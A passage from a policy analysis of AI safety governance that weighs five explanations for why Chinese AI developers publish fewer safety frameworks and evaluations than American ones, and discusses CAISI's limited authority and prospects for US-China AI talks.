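The Asia Society thinks the main practical obstacle is that the people who understand models well enough to evaluate them often aren't the people with authority. CAISI, for example, has the most expertise in the American government but can't block a release. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations, but it published reports on Chinese models in July, so the pause was brief or incomplete. China has several powerful regulators and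 a network of expert institutions, but no agency that clearly has the job of evaluating the most advanced models.

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. That attempt failed partly because general diplomats and security officials ran the talks, and the channel didn't survive the change of American president.

The talks could still fill some of the gaps in the table. A channel for reporting incidents would help show whether developers do what they say, because it could reveal failures that companies don't publish. It would not reveal Alibaba's thresholds or who makes the decisions there, so American negotiators would have to ask about those separately. The Asia Society suggests that weapons of mass destruction may be an easier subject to start with than hacking, since neither country wants other states or groups to acquire such weapons, while Chinese cyber operations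 against American infrastructure make hacking very sensitive.

### Why Chinese developers publish less

How worried Washington should be about Chinese silence depends on the reason for it. Five explanations are plausible, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What an analyst should see if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| Law | Chinese companies publish more soon after a law requires it, mostly on the topics it lists |
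| Open-weight business models | Chinese companies publish more about their closed models than about their open ones |
| Limited resources | The richest companies publish the most, and cheap rules appear before expensive tests |
| Distance from the frontier | Each company starts publishing as its models catch up with the leaders |
| Indifference to the risk | Companies avoid precautions that cost them anything, even in private |

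Law explains part of the current gap but not how it began. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks in 2023, more than two years before California required them. A better version of the legal argument is that Chinese companies are used to reporting to regulators, not the public. This habit probably discourages publication, but the required tests are mostly about content, so it can't explain why companies would have no thresholds for biological weapons. Thorbecke reports that Chinese officials plan legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI. If the new law requires companies to publish tests for severe risks and they quickly do so, the legal explanation will look much stronger.

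Giving models away as open weights may well affect what companies choose to test, but it seems a weak explanation for their silence on safety. The argument for it is that a company that gives its models away has little to gain from advertising their dangers and can't fix them after release. But OpenAI's thorough card for gpt-oss-120b shows that an open release doesn't prevent disclosure, although OpenAI earns its money from other models. Tencent's report on Hy4, another open model, is a better counterexample. Alibaba has kept its most powerful model closed, yet it isn't known to have published a framework for that one either.

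Limited resources can explain thin testing much better than they can explain the lack of a safety framework. OpenAI's figure for monitoring suggests how much computing power serious precautions can take, and export controls make computing power scarce in China. But writing a framework takes only a few people and some difficult decisions. Alibaba could easily afford one, and in SemiAnalysis's count, the Chinese start-ups published more safety results per company than the large companies did.

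The timing fits the explanation based on distance from the frontier. Z.ai delayed its weights in August, Moonshot reported its reduced hacking score in October, Tencent published its long card in November and DeepSeek its policy in December, all as Chinese models were becoming much better at hacking. But the American companies wrote their first frameworks when their models were far weaker than DeepSeek's are now. So if distance matters, companies must be responding to how far they are behind the leader rather than to how dangerous their own models are. The leading company gets the hardest questions from the public and can't point to a competitor that has already released a more dangerous model.

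The timing could also reflect growing pressure from Chinese officials, who released their framework on loss of control and other risks in September, or companies copying one another. If Baidu or StepFun published a framework soon without catching up technically, pressure or imitation would be the better explanation.

Indifference is the explanation that would worry a foreign government most, and the evidence against it differs by company. An indifferent developer would have little reason to pay for an assessment it couldn't veto, as DeepSeek did, or to make its model worse at something customers want, as Moonshot did. Z.ai's record is more mixed, because it held back weights for two weeks but never published the framework it promised in Seoul. For companies that have taken no such steps, an analyst has too little evidence to judge. Internal emails, testimony from former employees or a regulator's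 files would help most, because they could show whether a company ran tests it never published.

On current evidence, Chinese companies probably publish less about safety than American ones mainly because their models are less advanced and they are used to reporting to regulators. If so, they are likely to publish considerably more over the next year as their models improve, even without a new law. If they catch up with the American leaders and still publish nothing about severe risks, Washington will have a much better reason to suspect that they are indifferent to those risks.
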